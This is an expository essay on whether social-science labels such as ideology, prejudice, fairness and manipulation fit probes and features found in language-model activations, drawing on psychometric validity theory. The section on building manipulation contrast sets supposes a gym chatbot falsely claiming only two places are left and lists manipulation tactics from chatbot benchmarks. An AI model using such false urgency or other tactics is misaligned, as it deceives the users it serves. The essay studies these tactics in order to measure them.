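# Construct validity of social-science concepts as labels for probes and features in language models

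## What a concept label on a probe or feature asserts

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before producing output, and researchers can often predict properties of the text from those numbers. When a prediction works, they tend to name the result after the property. These properties were once as plain as sentence length, but researchers now write about ideology, prejudice, fairness and manipulation inside a model. These terms come from psychology and political science, where they refer to *constructs*, theoretical attributes that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from indicators such as votes, survey answers or behaviour. Both disciplines have spent decades studying when researchers are justified in naming a score after a construct. They call this the question of construct validity, and it applies to scores computed inside a language model as much as to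 scores from a questionnaire.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) gave three small open models from 2023 (Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b) 552 prompts, each asking for a statement by one named US politician. They then used the models' activations to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a position between −1 (most liberal) and 1 (most conservative) that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. For politicians not used in the fitting, the best predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. They describe the models as containing a linear representation of American political ideology.

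The same numbers could also reflect party, the obvious candidate because each prompt contains little more than a name. Party alone could account for much of the correlation. If two parties of equal size do not overlap on the scale, a score that separates them perfectly but orders the members of each party at random has a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true ordering. Only the increase from 0.75 to 0.85 requires information finer than party. That information might be ideology, but it might also be home region or the published DW-NOMINATE scores, which were probably in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues raise this last concern and answer it with further tests on essays and news outlets.

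### How a vector becomes a score

At each layer, and for each word or word fragment of a text, the model computes a vector of numbers called *activations*, typically with between a hundred and several thousand entries. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has only two entries, and that two conservative texts have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3) while two liberal texts have (1, 2) and (1, 4). Subtracting the liberal average, (1, 3), from the conservative average, (4, 2), gives (3, −1), which is called a *difference-of-means direction*. To score a new text, one multiplies its activations by the direction entry by entry and adds the results, so a text at (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 7.

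A *linear probe* has the same form, score = w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. With w = (3, −1) and b = −5, the four texts above score 3, 7, −4 and −6, and zero separates the two groups. For each concept, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) applies both recipes to the same 243 completions that express the concept and 243 neutral ones. These texts are the only information about the concept that either recipe uses. If the conservative texts are also longer or angrier, the direction will point partly towards length or anger.

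A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller neural network trained without labels to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. If the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the vector (4, 2) is either four of the first plus two of the second, or two of the third, and the training favours the solution with fewer active entries. Each entry is a *feature*, which has no name until somebody looks at the texts on which it is most active and proposes one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, date the use of this method on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. A person supplies the name for both probes and features, before the direction is found for a probe and afterwards for a feature.

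For yes-or-no labels, the usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If the positives score 7 and 1 and the negatives score 3 and −4, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Success of this kind on examples the probe was not trained on is called *decodability*.

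Klein (2026) shows algebraically in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that even perfect decodability does not establish what a score measures. Suppose T is 1 for conservative texts and 0 for liberal ones, and N is 1 when a text mentions the Republican Party and 0 otherwise. N is a *nuisance attribute*, a property distinct from the target that may occur along with it. The score T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 for conservative texts and 0 or 0.5 for liberal ones. Every conservative text still outranks every liberal one, so this score has an AUROC of 1, just as T does. But adding a mention of the party without changing the text's politics shifts the mixed score half as much as changing the politics from liberal to conservative would. Any positive weight on N below 1 also keeps the AUROC at 1 while making the score depend on whether the text mentions the party.

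### Validity belongs to an interpretation

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, theorists in the first half of the twentieth century treated validity as a fixed property of a test, which they could express as a statistical index of its agreement with other measures. This is adequate when everyone accepts the other measure. For example, an employer who wants to predict workers' output only needs to correlate test scores with output.

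Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, consider cases in which no such criterion exists. Their example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. The correlation with sweating needs no interpretation, but using it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might measure academic ambition instead. They therefore add more correlations. X correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition. They call the system of relations that a theory predicts a *nomological network*, and in their account the network also gives the construct its meaning. Two people can therefore rightly disagree, on the same evidence, about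 whether a test measures "aggressiveness" if one means only open assault and the other also includes repressed hostility.

Like the sweating result, a correlation of 0.85 with DW-NOMINATE can stand alone as a prediction, but it needs the rest of the network to count as a finding about ideology.

Cronbach and Meehl warn that a good test should separate groups only roughly, because real groups overlap. This fits awkwardly with how probing papers report success. An intelligence item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren "would surely be suspect", and an "ideology" score that perfectly sorted Democrats from Republicans would similarly look like a detector of party. Perfect sorting proves little in Congress, where the parties' voting scores hardly overlap, but it would be a bad sign among ordinary voters, whose positions are far more mixed.

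Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure in which researchers measure several traits by several methods and compare all the correlations. *Convergent validity* is agreement between independent measures of the same construct. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that a score does not follow some other construct, and without it, convergence is weak evidence of validity. For example, in the 1934 data they reanalyzed, classmates' ratings of children's courtesy correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of the same children's honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The method influenced the scores far more than the trait did. A probe's method includes its prompt template, its layer, and its way of averaging over words, and two probes built on the same template may agree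 only because they share it.

Campbell and Fiske place *reliability* and validity on one scale, according to how much the methods of measurement differ. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure a trait by nearly identical methods, whereas validity requires agreement between very different ones. A probe is reliable to the degree that its score stays the same under changes that should not matter, such as rephrasing a prompt or choosing a different random sample of training texts. A probe labeled "ideology" could meet this standard even if its direction tracks party instead.

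Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", never a test. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, developed this idea into a theory that treats validity as a property of how people interpret and use a score, not of the instrument itself. The same probe could therefore be a good measure of party and a poor measure of ideology. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, also called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", which later findings can strengthen or undo.

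Messick described two ways a measure can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can pick up variation unrelated to the construct. Both affect *content validity*, the degree to which the test items, or a probe's example texts, cover the whole defined concept and nothing else. A set of "ideology" examples that deals only with abortion and immigration leaves out economic policy. If every conservative text in the set carries a Republican's name, the examples also differ by party. One of Messick's illustrations is a reading test whose passage some pupils already know well, so they score high for reasons unrelated to reading. A model that had memorised the published scores of famous senators would have much the same advantage.

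Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, which raises the question of whether construct validity applies to a language model. Messick's usage is wider. He defines a score as "any coding or summarization of observed consistencies" and allows it to describe objects and institutions as well as persons, so a number computed from a model's activations qualifies.

### From questionnaires to benchmarks and probes

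The vocabulary reached computer science largely through Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which argued that researchers in the field tended to confuse a construct with its *operationalisation*, the procedure that turns it into a number. One of their examples is COMPAS, which scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so the score can reflect policing even though its name refers only to the defendant. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises their framework as dividing construct validity into seven components. These include content validity, convergent validity and hypothesis validity, the last meaning whether the measurements support what researchers already know about the construct.

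Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied construct validity to language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025). A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and developers tend to report its results as if they were the capability itself. Kearns (2025) shows in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that when researchers analyze benchmark results with the statistical models psychologists use to extract human abilities from test scores, the "capability" that emerges is often a stand-in for model size.

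Probes have this problem too, along with some of their own. If a mathematics benchmark's questions are fair and new to the model, a right answer is a small sample of what people care about, whereas the value of w·h + b matters only through its interpretation. A probe is also fitted to the labels, so some agreement with them is built in, and researchers usually pick the best of many fits. Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on the activations of each of Llama-2-7b-chat's 1,024 attention heads, and the figure of about 0.85 comes from the best one. Testing on held-out politicians limits how much fitting and selection inflate the agreement, but it does not correct a confusion already present in the labels.

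Probes also differ from benchmarks in what they score. A benchmark ranks models by giving each one a score, while a probe ranks texts within a single model, and a different model needs a new direction. The label "ideology" on a probe could therefore describe the text, the speaker the model is imitating, or the model itself. The prompts about politicians vary the speaker, so the scores are evidence of how the model portrays Elizabeth Warren or Rand Paul, but they do not show that the model has political leanings of its own.

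Despite these handicaps, experimenters have one large advantage with language models that psychologists lack with their subjects. They can rewrite a text a thousand times with one property changed, record the activations on every run, and even alter the activations directly.

### Presence, measurement and use

A researcher who labels a direction "ideology" may be claiming that the activations contain information about ideology, that the score measures ideology, or that the model uses ideology to produce its output. Each claim needs its own evidence.

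Presence is the easiest claim to establish, because a probe only has to predict held-out labels better than a sensible baseline does. A score of 0.85, against roughly 0.15 for randomly shuffled labels, is more than enough. The claim is correspondingly weak. If a model's activations identify a senator, a probe may well be able to predict the senator's party, state, age and religion from them. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many things that probes could extract from activations. Looking back on that work, Barez and colleagues still urge care about what to conclude from the presence of information.

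To measure ideology, a score must change with ideology and stay the same when only other things change. Convergent and discriminant evidence bear on whether it does, and decodability cannot replace them. If T is ideology and N is another variable, the score T + 0.5N passes any test of whether ideology is present, but it fails as a measure of ideology because it also changes with N.

A label may assert that the model uses the direction in its computation. A direction might predict ideology without error even though nothing later in the network depends on it. The standard test of use is *steering*, in which an experimenter adds the direction to the activations during generation and looks for a change in the output. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered with directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores because their role in the model's decisions was unclear.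 A successful steering experiment still does not establish what the direction measures. If the direction mixes ideology with party vocabulary, adding it may well produce more Republican-sounding text, and the experimenter cannot tell which of the two caused the change. Evidence about what a direction measures also does not show that the model uses it, so Klein limits his conclusions to what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it.

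The word "representation" makes it easy to confuse a claim about presence with one about measurement. Kim and colleagues call a concept linearly represented if linear probes predict it accurately and more flexible probes do no better. By that definition, representation is a kind of presence. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), summarizing probing work on political perspective, describes ideological dimensions as "internally represented geometric structures" and "not merely surface-level text patterns". Most readers will take that as at least a claim about measurement, which a prediction from politicians' names cannot support without further evidence. Cronbach and Meehl expected anyone who publishes a test to state the proposed interpretation, how well the evidence supports it, and what that evidence is. A one-word label does not supply even the interpretation,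 because it could mean presence, measurement or use.

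## Defining a disputed concept before measuring it

"Ideology" can mean a set of views about taxes, an attitude towards tradition, loyalty to a party, or a whole picture of how society works. A researcher testing whether a score measures ideology has to choose among these meanings, because evidence for one may count against another. Political scientists often describe this choice using the four levels from Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001).

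The top level is the *background concept*, which covers everything people commonly mean by the word. The researcher picks one of these meanings and writes an explicit definition, the *systematised concept*. For ideology, this might be "support for less government intervention in the economy, as expressed in a statement". The next level down is the *indicators*, the procedures that assign scores. A probe's indicators include its labeled texts, prompt template, layer and fitted direction. The bottom level is the scores, such as 7 for one text and −4 for another. Researchers also use the scores to revise the levels above. For example, if a statement demanding tariffs gets a surprising score, the definition may need a clause about foreign trade.

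The levels separate two kinds of objection to a score. Suppose a researcher gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when its long-dominant party lost the presidency. One critic may think the researcher misapplied a definition based on competitive elections, while another wants a definition that includes economic equality. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a matter of measurement validity. The second concerns the background concept, so checking the scores cannot resolve it.

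Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt this scheme to the evaluation of generative AI, which they regard as a social-science measurement problem. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. A researcher who wants to measure it might start by choosing the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. A general definition such as text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" is still too vague, so the researcher lists observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases, and decides how to combine them, perhaps by adding up the occurrences. The researcher writes instructions for annotators or trains a classifier only after these steps. Before then, people can criticize the list without understanding the software that will produce the scores. A colleague can point out that the list omits slurs, and disabled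 people can object that it omits calling them "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts. Social scientists who use models as annotators often do the same. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) identifies 50 tasks in 27 journal articles for which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept. The researchers did not try to define the concept for 29 of these tasks. Only four tasks had prompts with detailed criteria for what to include and exclude, and one of the other prompts simply asked whether a post was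 "offensive".

Those researchers left the definition to the model. With a probe, whoever writes or labels the contrasting texts sets the definition. Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE scores as labels, so they in effect defined ideology as whatever orders legislators by their votes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, call the general habit "measurement by renaming". A researcher computes a convenient geometric quantity, most commonly the similarity between two embeddings (vectors that represent texts), and gives it the name of a social concept. They wrote about embeddings, but researchers can name a difference of means between two loosely chosen sets of texts in the same way.

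A usable definition also has to specify how to classify borderline cases. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026) divides constructs into components. *Detection* requires evidence that a text concerns the right subject, and *distinction* separates the construct from neighbours that share its vocabulary. Some constructs add *appraisal*, which requires the text to evaluate what it mentions. A text that mentions a president while expressing outrage about something else would fail on appraisal. Under the same scheme, a text would count as prejudiced only if it concerned a social group, differed from general rudeness, and endorsed the hostile view. A newspaper report that quotes a racist speech does not endorse it, but annotators given only the word "prejudice" might well label the report as prejudiced.

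### Disagreements that better data cannot settle

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship without points, judges or a final, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. The teams play a game like skittles, with one relying on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Supporters could agree on the speed and path of every ball and still disagree about the champions, because they give speed and direction different weights. More measurements of the balls would not settle the disagreement. Gallie argued that disputes about art, democracy and Christian doctrine are also "not resolvable by argument of any kind", although each side has respectable arguments and evidence.

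According to Gallie, people use an essentially contested concept to credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and what counts as achieving it changes unpredictably with circumstances. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs. Gallie considers the objection that the sides may be using one word for several concepts. He replies that they are contesting the same thing if they all derive their views from an example whose authority they accept, such as an admired team whose play they are trying to revive.

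Fairness fits this account well. Calling a decision fair praises it, and people who disagree about whether fair pay means equal pay or pay in proportion to work still agree on some examples of fairness, such as a judge who ignores a defendant's wealth. A survey of annotators can show how many people hold each view, but not which view is right.

Left–right ideology fits Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts poorly, because calling someone conservative need not be praise or blame. Gallie thought it would be absurd to prefer one purely descriptive classification to another without specific evidential or methodological reasons. Better data can supply such reasons for ideology. If a second dimension predicts votes that a single dimension misses, that is a reason to include it.

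People use the words "prejudice" and "manipulation" both to describe conduct and to condemn it. Gallie wrote about concepts that name achievements, so his account covers these two only if it extends to concepts that name failings. The extension seems natural. A company may accept every fact about how its countdown timer affects customers and still deny that the timer is "manipulative".

Researchers can measure a disputed concept without resolving the dispute, since their scores only have to match the definition they chose. In a later reflection on his work with Collier, Adcock holds that researchers should justify their definition by their goals and context rather than claim it is inherently right. A school that wants to reduce insults might define prejudice as antipathy, while an employer checking job advertisements might care more about stereotypes. But a definition far from anything people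 mean by the word will mislead them.

Adcock also discusses critics from interpretive social science, which studies how people understand their own actions. One of them, Frederic Schaffer, objects that researchers' definitions favour the meanings that matter to researchers over those that matter to the people they study. Adcock rejects Schaffer's "positivist" label for this approach but accepts that the standard of measurement validity does not extend to interpretive research. Schaffer's objection has some force for prejudice, since the people a text targets may recognise hostility that the researcher's definition leaves out.

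### Which texts change sides

The choice between two definitions of a concept affects a probe only through the texts they label differently.

If annotators must place a speech that promises higher pensions and less immigration on a single left–right dimension, its label depends on which promise they find more important. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right but which supports left-leaning economic policies. The paper therefore uses separate probes for four dimensions: equality versus the market, globe versus nation, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. The speech would then be left-wing on the economy and right-wing on the nation. If ideology instead means party identity, policy positions don't affect the label.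 The statement "I have always voted Republican, and I want a higher minimum wage" is right-wing by party, though left-wing by economic policy. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) calls the direction it locates "partisan", a narrower word that would suit this definition better than "ideology".

A definition with several dimensions still requires judgment. Hu and colleagues combine each pole with a list of topics. One dimension sets liberty, on the left, against authority, and its topics include guns. Taken literally, this puts a defence of gun ownership as an individual freedom on the left, where few Americans would place it. At one layer of Llama-3-8B, they also found that the activations for pro-market statements were more mixed with those for statements about civil liberty. They regard this as a confusion of right-wing and left-wing concepts, but a libertarian would find the overlap unsurprising.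 The definition must also set how much each indicator counts. The Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis, has far fewer economic questions than social ones. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates that switching from one extreme answer to the other moves a respondent by an average of 1.11 points on an economic question and 0.47 on a social one.

Psychologists have defined prejudice as antipathy towards a group, as a stereotyped belief about it, or as an automatic association that a person might consciously reject. They try to detect such associations with reaction-time tasks such as the Implicit Association Test. "I can't stand those people" expresses antipathy without a stereotype, while "Asian students are naturally good at maths" expresses a stereotype without obvious antipathy. A story in which every surgeon is "he" and every nurse is "she"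 contains no insult or explicit generalisation, but it fits a common association. Under the third definition, a single story may not be enough to assign a label, because one male surgeon is unremarkable and the association becomes visible only across many texts. The definition therefore changes what counts as an example as well as its label.

The main competing definitions of fairness are based on equality, proportionality and procedure. Suppose a team shares a bonus equally although Maria did most of the work. The split is fair if fairness means equal shares, but unfair if it means shares in proportion to contribution. If the team instead agrees to draw lots and Tom wins the whole bonus, the procedure may be fair even though the result is neither equal nor proportional. A "fairness" label can also mean that a text is about fairness. An annotator looking for the fairness concerns described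 in Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological classification of moral values, could mark both stories as relevant without deciding whether anyone behaved fairly.

Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, others as influence that bypasses reason, and others as pressure that falls short of coercion. A salesman who conceals his commission but gives accurate reasons to buy uses hidden influence, although the customer can still reason about the purchase. A friend who says "if you don't lend me the money, I'll never speak to you again" applies pressure openly. A charity letter with a distressing photograph might bypass the reader's reasoning without hiding its purpose or threatening anything. The salesman's words may be identical whether or not the customer knows about the commission, so someone labeling the text can't tell from it alone whether the influence is hidden.

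### Whose attribute the score describes

A researcher has to define "ideology" or "prejudice" and also say whose ideology or prejudice the score describes. The second step matters when, for example, a user asks a language model to speak as a conservative senator and it writes, "We should tax imports to protect American jobs."

One sentence can receive different ideology labels even when the definition of ideology stays the same, because the label can apply to different things. Suppose a model instructed to speak as a conservative writes a sentence supporting tariffs. If right-wing means favouring free markets, the *text* leans left. The *simulated speaker* is conservative, because the instruction specified it. A *reader's perception* may go either way, depending on whether the reader associates tariffs with Donald Trump or with trade unions. The *model's own disposition* is separate, since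 the same model might argue against tariffs when a user asks for advice without assigning it a role.

Kim and colleagues varied the simulated speaker, and *Don't Ask* (2026) isolates the speaker's role more cleanly. For each probe, the model answered the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under two system prompts, instructions that set its role before the conversation begins. The direction comes from the difference in activations between the two sets of answers. Because the questions are identical, the contrast depends on the assigned role and any changes it causes in the wording of the answers. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* suggests an interpretation of political probing that fits such designs, in which the model maps a context, including demographic cues, to beliefs that would be plausible in it. This interpretation leaves open what the model itself believes.

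Hu and colleagues labeled statements, but they describe their aim as uncovering models' "internal political states" and say that the vectors can detect a model's internal stance. A model has to process left-wing and right-wing statements differently to understand them, whatever stance it might take, so these labels are evidence about the politics of the text. A claim about the model's stance would need evidence from what it writes or recommends, across many questions and wordings, when no one has told it which side to take.

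A researcher can separate some of these attributes by experiment. Changing only the supposed speaker of the tariff sentence, from a conservative to a socialist, shows how much the score depends on the speaker, while changing the policy and keeping the same speaker shows how much it depends on the text. To measure perception, the researcher needs labels from readers and has to say which readers, because American and French voters may label the same sentence differently.

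### Whether human constructs apply to a model at all

A more basic objection is that models may have no ideology or prejudice to measure. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adopts the condition that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Psychologists can reasonably assume that people have traits such as anxiety, but they cannot assume this of a statistical model without a body or a continuous life. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". In other studies he reviews, answers to personality questionnaires grouped mainly by whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score, rather than by trait. Lin notes that such failures do not prove that the construct is absent, because the questionnaire may not suit models.

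One reply is that a score can describe a text without implying that the model has any attitude. A program that counts angry words can score a speech as angry, but the score is not evidence that the program is angry. Similarly, a probe can use a model's activations to sort speeches by ideology even if the model has no ideology.

In Lin's workflow, researchers first decide whether they are using the language model as a research tool, studying its behaviour, using it to simulate people, or treating it as a model of human thought. A tool for labeling text mainly needs to agree with human coders or another accepted standard. A claim about the model's behaviour needs much more, including stable results across rewordings and evidence that distinguishes the construct from related ones. A simulation must match data from a defined human population, and a model of human thought also requires interventions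 on the language model's internal workings. Lin considers it a category error to support a claim about the model with evidence that only validates a tool. Agreement with human coders can therefore justify using a probe to sort speeches, but not saying that the probe measures "internal political states".

How strong the objection is also depends on the definition. A model may have no feelings, and therefore no antipathy, but it can literally have a statistical association between "nurse" and "she". Similarly, the concept of manipulation is easier to apply to a model if it is defined by the effect on a reader than if it requires an intention to deceive. If a researcher finds gendered associations in a model and reports them as "prejudice", readers may assume that the model is also hostile.

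Psychologists use the term *jingle fallacy* for the mistake of treating different constructs as the same because they share a name. To avoid it, Lin proposes that researchers start with a name for the measured behaviour, such as "response-organization tendency". They may write "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns" after arguing explicitly that the behaviour resembles the human trait. Lin reserves the unqualified human term for when tests have shown that the measurement is equivalent in humans and models. By this rule, the probes from Hu and colleagues would measure something like "left–right leaning of statements".

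### What to do about rival definitions

The simplest policy is to choose one definition and include it in the name. "Antipathy towards ethnic groups, as expressed in a text" is a clumsy label for a probe, but readers can tell what the probe should and should not detect. The definition is narrow, so a moderator who uses this probe to find prejudice in general will miss polite stereotypes. The name also helps only if people keep using it.

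A researcher can also train one probe for each definition, as Hu and colleagues did for their four dimensions. If probes for hidden influence and for pressure rank new texts in nearly the same order, the choice between them may matter little for those texts. However, the rankings might match only because every manipulative text in the training data was both secretive and threatening. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers list the facets of a concept before any modelling and collect clear high, clear low and borderline examples. They want a research community to agree broadly on these examples, which is difficult for a contested concept. The texts everyone agrees on are mostly those that get the same label under every rival definition. To distinguish the definitions, researchers therefore need to label the borderline texts separately under each one.

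Researchers can also keep the disagreement in the labels. Li and colleagues note that language researchers might once have discarded differences between annotators as errors, but increasingly treat them as information about ambiguity and subjectivity. An easy way to use this information is to label each text with the share of annotators who call it prejudiced, but averaging can erase the distinction the researcher wanted to keep.

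Suppose that half the annotators define prejudice as antipathy and half as stereotyping. A least-squares probe trained on the first group's labels has weights (2, 0), and one trained on the second group's labels has weights (0, 2). Least-squares weights are a linear function of the labels, so a probe trained on the averaged labels has the average weights, (1, 1). A text with activations (1, 0) scores 2 for antipathy and 0 for stereotyping, and a text with activations (0, 1) scores the reverse. Both score 1 on the averaged probe, as does a text with activations (0.5, 0.5), which is mildly prejudiced by either definition.

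Keeping each annotator's labels separate avoids this if the researcher also asks annotators which definition they used. It costs more, and some disagreement will still come from carelessness. Having annotators label some texts twice helps identify carelessness, because an annotator who applies a different definition should still agree with herself.

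## Building the contrasting examples: manipulation

A researcher who wants a "manipulation" direction needs a group of manipulative texts and a comparison group. A simple additive model shows how much any difference between the two groups other than manipulation contributes to the direction.

Assume that each attribute of a text, such as emotional language or a hidden goal, adds a fixed vector u to the activations whenever it occurs. If 90% of the texts in a group use emotional language, the group's average activations contain 0.9 of the vector for emotional language. The difference-of-means direction is therefore

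d = Σ (p⁺ − p⁻)·u

The sum runs over all attributes, p⁺ is the share of positive examples that have the attribute, and p⁻ is the share of negative examples that have it. If emotional language appears in 90% of the manipulative texts and 30% of the others, the "manipulation" direction includes 0.6 times the vector for emotional language. An attribute equally common in both groups cancels out, no matter how strongly it affects the activations.

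Even with a weight of only 0.6, emotional language can raise a text's score more than a hidden goal does. Suppose a hidden goal occurs in every manipulative text and in none of the others, and adds (2, 0), while emotional language adds (0, 3). The direction is then (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 3) = (2, 1.8). A hidden goal raises a text's score by 2 × 2 = 4, and emotional language raises it by 3 × 1.8 = 5.4, so a tearful but honest appeal scores higher than a calm message with a hidden goal.

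A trained probe can sometimes do better than a difference of means, because it can learn from exceptions such as unemotional manipulative texts and emotional honest ones. If the data contain no exceptions, no method of fitting can tell the two attributes apart. The additive model is also a simplification, since a deadline and a lie may affect the activations differently when they combine into false urgency. The vectors of two attributes can also overlap, so balancing one attribute does not always remove its influence. The formula is still a good guide to which imbalances to look for.

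The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If the negatives are small talk, "trying to change someone's mind" occurs in all the positives and none of the negatives, so it is fully included in the direction. Honest attempts to persuade share this feature, so using them as negatives cancels it out. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives harmful and harmless prompts as a typical pair of contrasting datasets, but such prompts could easily differ in topic as well as harm. By contrast, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that are identical except for the answer option at the end, so topic, tone and length cancel almost completely. This works for traits that fit a multiple-choice question, but manipulation often develops over several turns of a conversation, which one answer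 option can't capture.

### From a definition to a set of texts

The first step is to choose among rival definitions of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which has open goals, relies on facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to reflect, and from coercion, which forcibly restricts the person's options.

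The next step is to list the facets of the definition, the distinct forms that manipulation can take. Akbulut and colleagues track eight manipulative cues, prioritised after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of simulated chatbot conversations, uses seven tactics from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Contro and colleagues chose these partly because the public understands them easily, and do not claim that the list is complete. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for manipulation in conversations, distinguishes fifteen strategies. Sorting all thirty entries by how the influence works gives six facets, and none of the three lists covers all six.

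| Facet | Akbulut and colleagues | Contro and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and guilt | appeals to fear, appeals to guilt | fear enhancement, guilt-tripping, emotional blackmail | emotional blackmail |
| Social pressure | conformity pressure, maligning other groups | peer pressure, reciprocity pressure | none |
| Self-doubt | doubt about one's perception, doubt about one's environment | gaslighting, negging (undermining someone's confidence) | subverting the user's perspective, denying facts |
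| False or distorted information | false promises, false urgency or scarcity | none | fabrication, faked authority, obfuscation, false urgency, doubling down |
| Flattery and dependence | none | none | two kinds of sycophancy, dependency |
| Concealed strategy | none | none | bluffing, feint and bait, tactical deception, feigned weakness |

The gaps matter because a facet with no positive examples has p⁺ = 0 and adds nothing to the direction. A probe trained only on the seven tactics from Contro and colleagues might detect a false "two places left" message only if its activations resemble those for guilt-tripping or peer pressure.

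Covering every facet also has a drawback, because it reduces each facet's weight in the direction. If each of the six facets appears in a sixth of the positives and none of the negatives, each enters the direction with a weight of about 0.17. Anything that all the positives share and the negatives lack, such as the style of the one person who wrote them, enters with a weight of 1. A general "manipulation" direction therefore depends on the facets having something in common in the activations, and on the researcher removing everything else the positives share.

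The negative examples should share the features that often accompany manipulation. Suppose a gym's chatbot tries to get a member to renew by writing, "Only two places are left at this price", when there are plenty. One matching negative is honest persuasion: "You came three times a week last year, so renewing costs you less than day passes." Another is open pressure: "If you don't renew by Friday, you'll lose your locker", where this is true and part of the contract. In a third, the chatbot quotes a wrong price because its price list is out of date. All four messages can have the same topic, goal, tone and length. The honest argument also attempts to persuade, the locker warning is also urgent, and the wrong price is also false, so none of these features alone distinguishes the manipulative message from all the negatives.

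The wrong price has to be an honest mistake, because a deliberate lie is manipulation under the definition from Akbulut and colleagues. Under a definition that separates lying from manipulation, the negative examples could include deliberate lies.

A few such negatives are not enough, because an attribute cancels only if it is equally frequent in the positives and negatives. If 40% of the positives mention a deadline but only 10% of the negatives do, 0.3 of the deadline vector remains. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026), which studies language models that label texts for social scientists, proposes splitting a construct into yes-or-no questions and recording the passage that justifies each answer. A researcher can adapt this procedure to find imbalances in a contrast set. If annotators answer such questions about every text, including questions about tone and topic, the researcher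 can calculate p⁺ and p⁻ for each attribute before recording any activations.

Annotators can't answer some of these questions from the text alone, such as whether only two places are really left. All four versions should therefore start with the relevant facts, such as the gym's booking record, so that annotators and the model read the same evidence. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark for the manipulation of information in conversations, gave its annotators a full packet of evidence for each case. Two annotators then agreed on 83% of a sample of 100. The paper cautions that this tests whether people can reproduce the labels given the evidence, rather than whether they could detect manipulation from the clip alone. A probe that receives only the conversation also lacks the evidence, so it can match such labels only through whatever in the conversation happens to correlate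 with them.

### Rating the texts and reporting agreement

Test developers ask experts to check whether the items fit the definition. A common summary is the *content validity ratio*. If N experts rate an item and n of them call it essential to the construct, the ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when no expert calls the item essential, to 1, when all of them do. If nine of ten experts consider the false message about places essential, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5 = 0.8. A high ratio is more likely to occur by chance with a small panel. With five experts, four "essential" votes give a ratio of 0.6, and experts who flipped coins would cast four or more such votes about 19% of the time. With ten experts, they would cast nine or more about 1% of the time.

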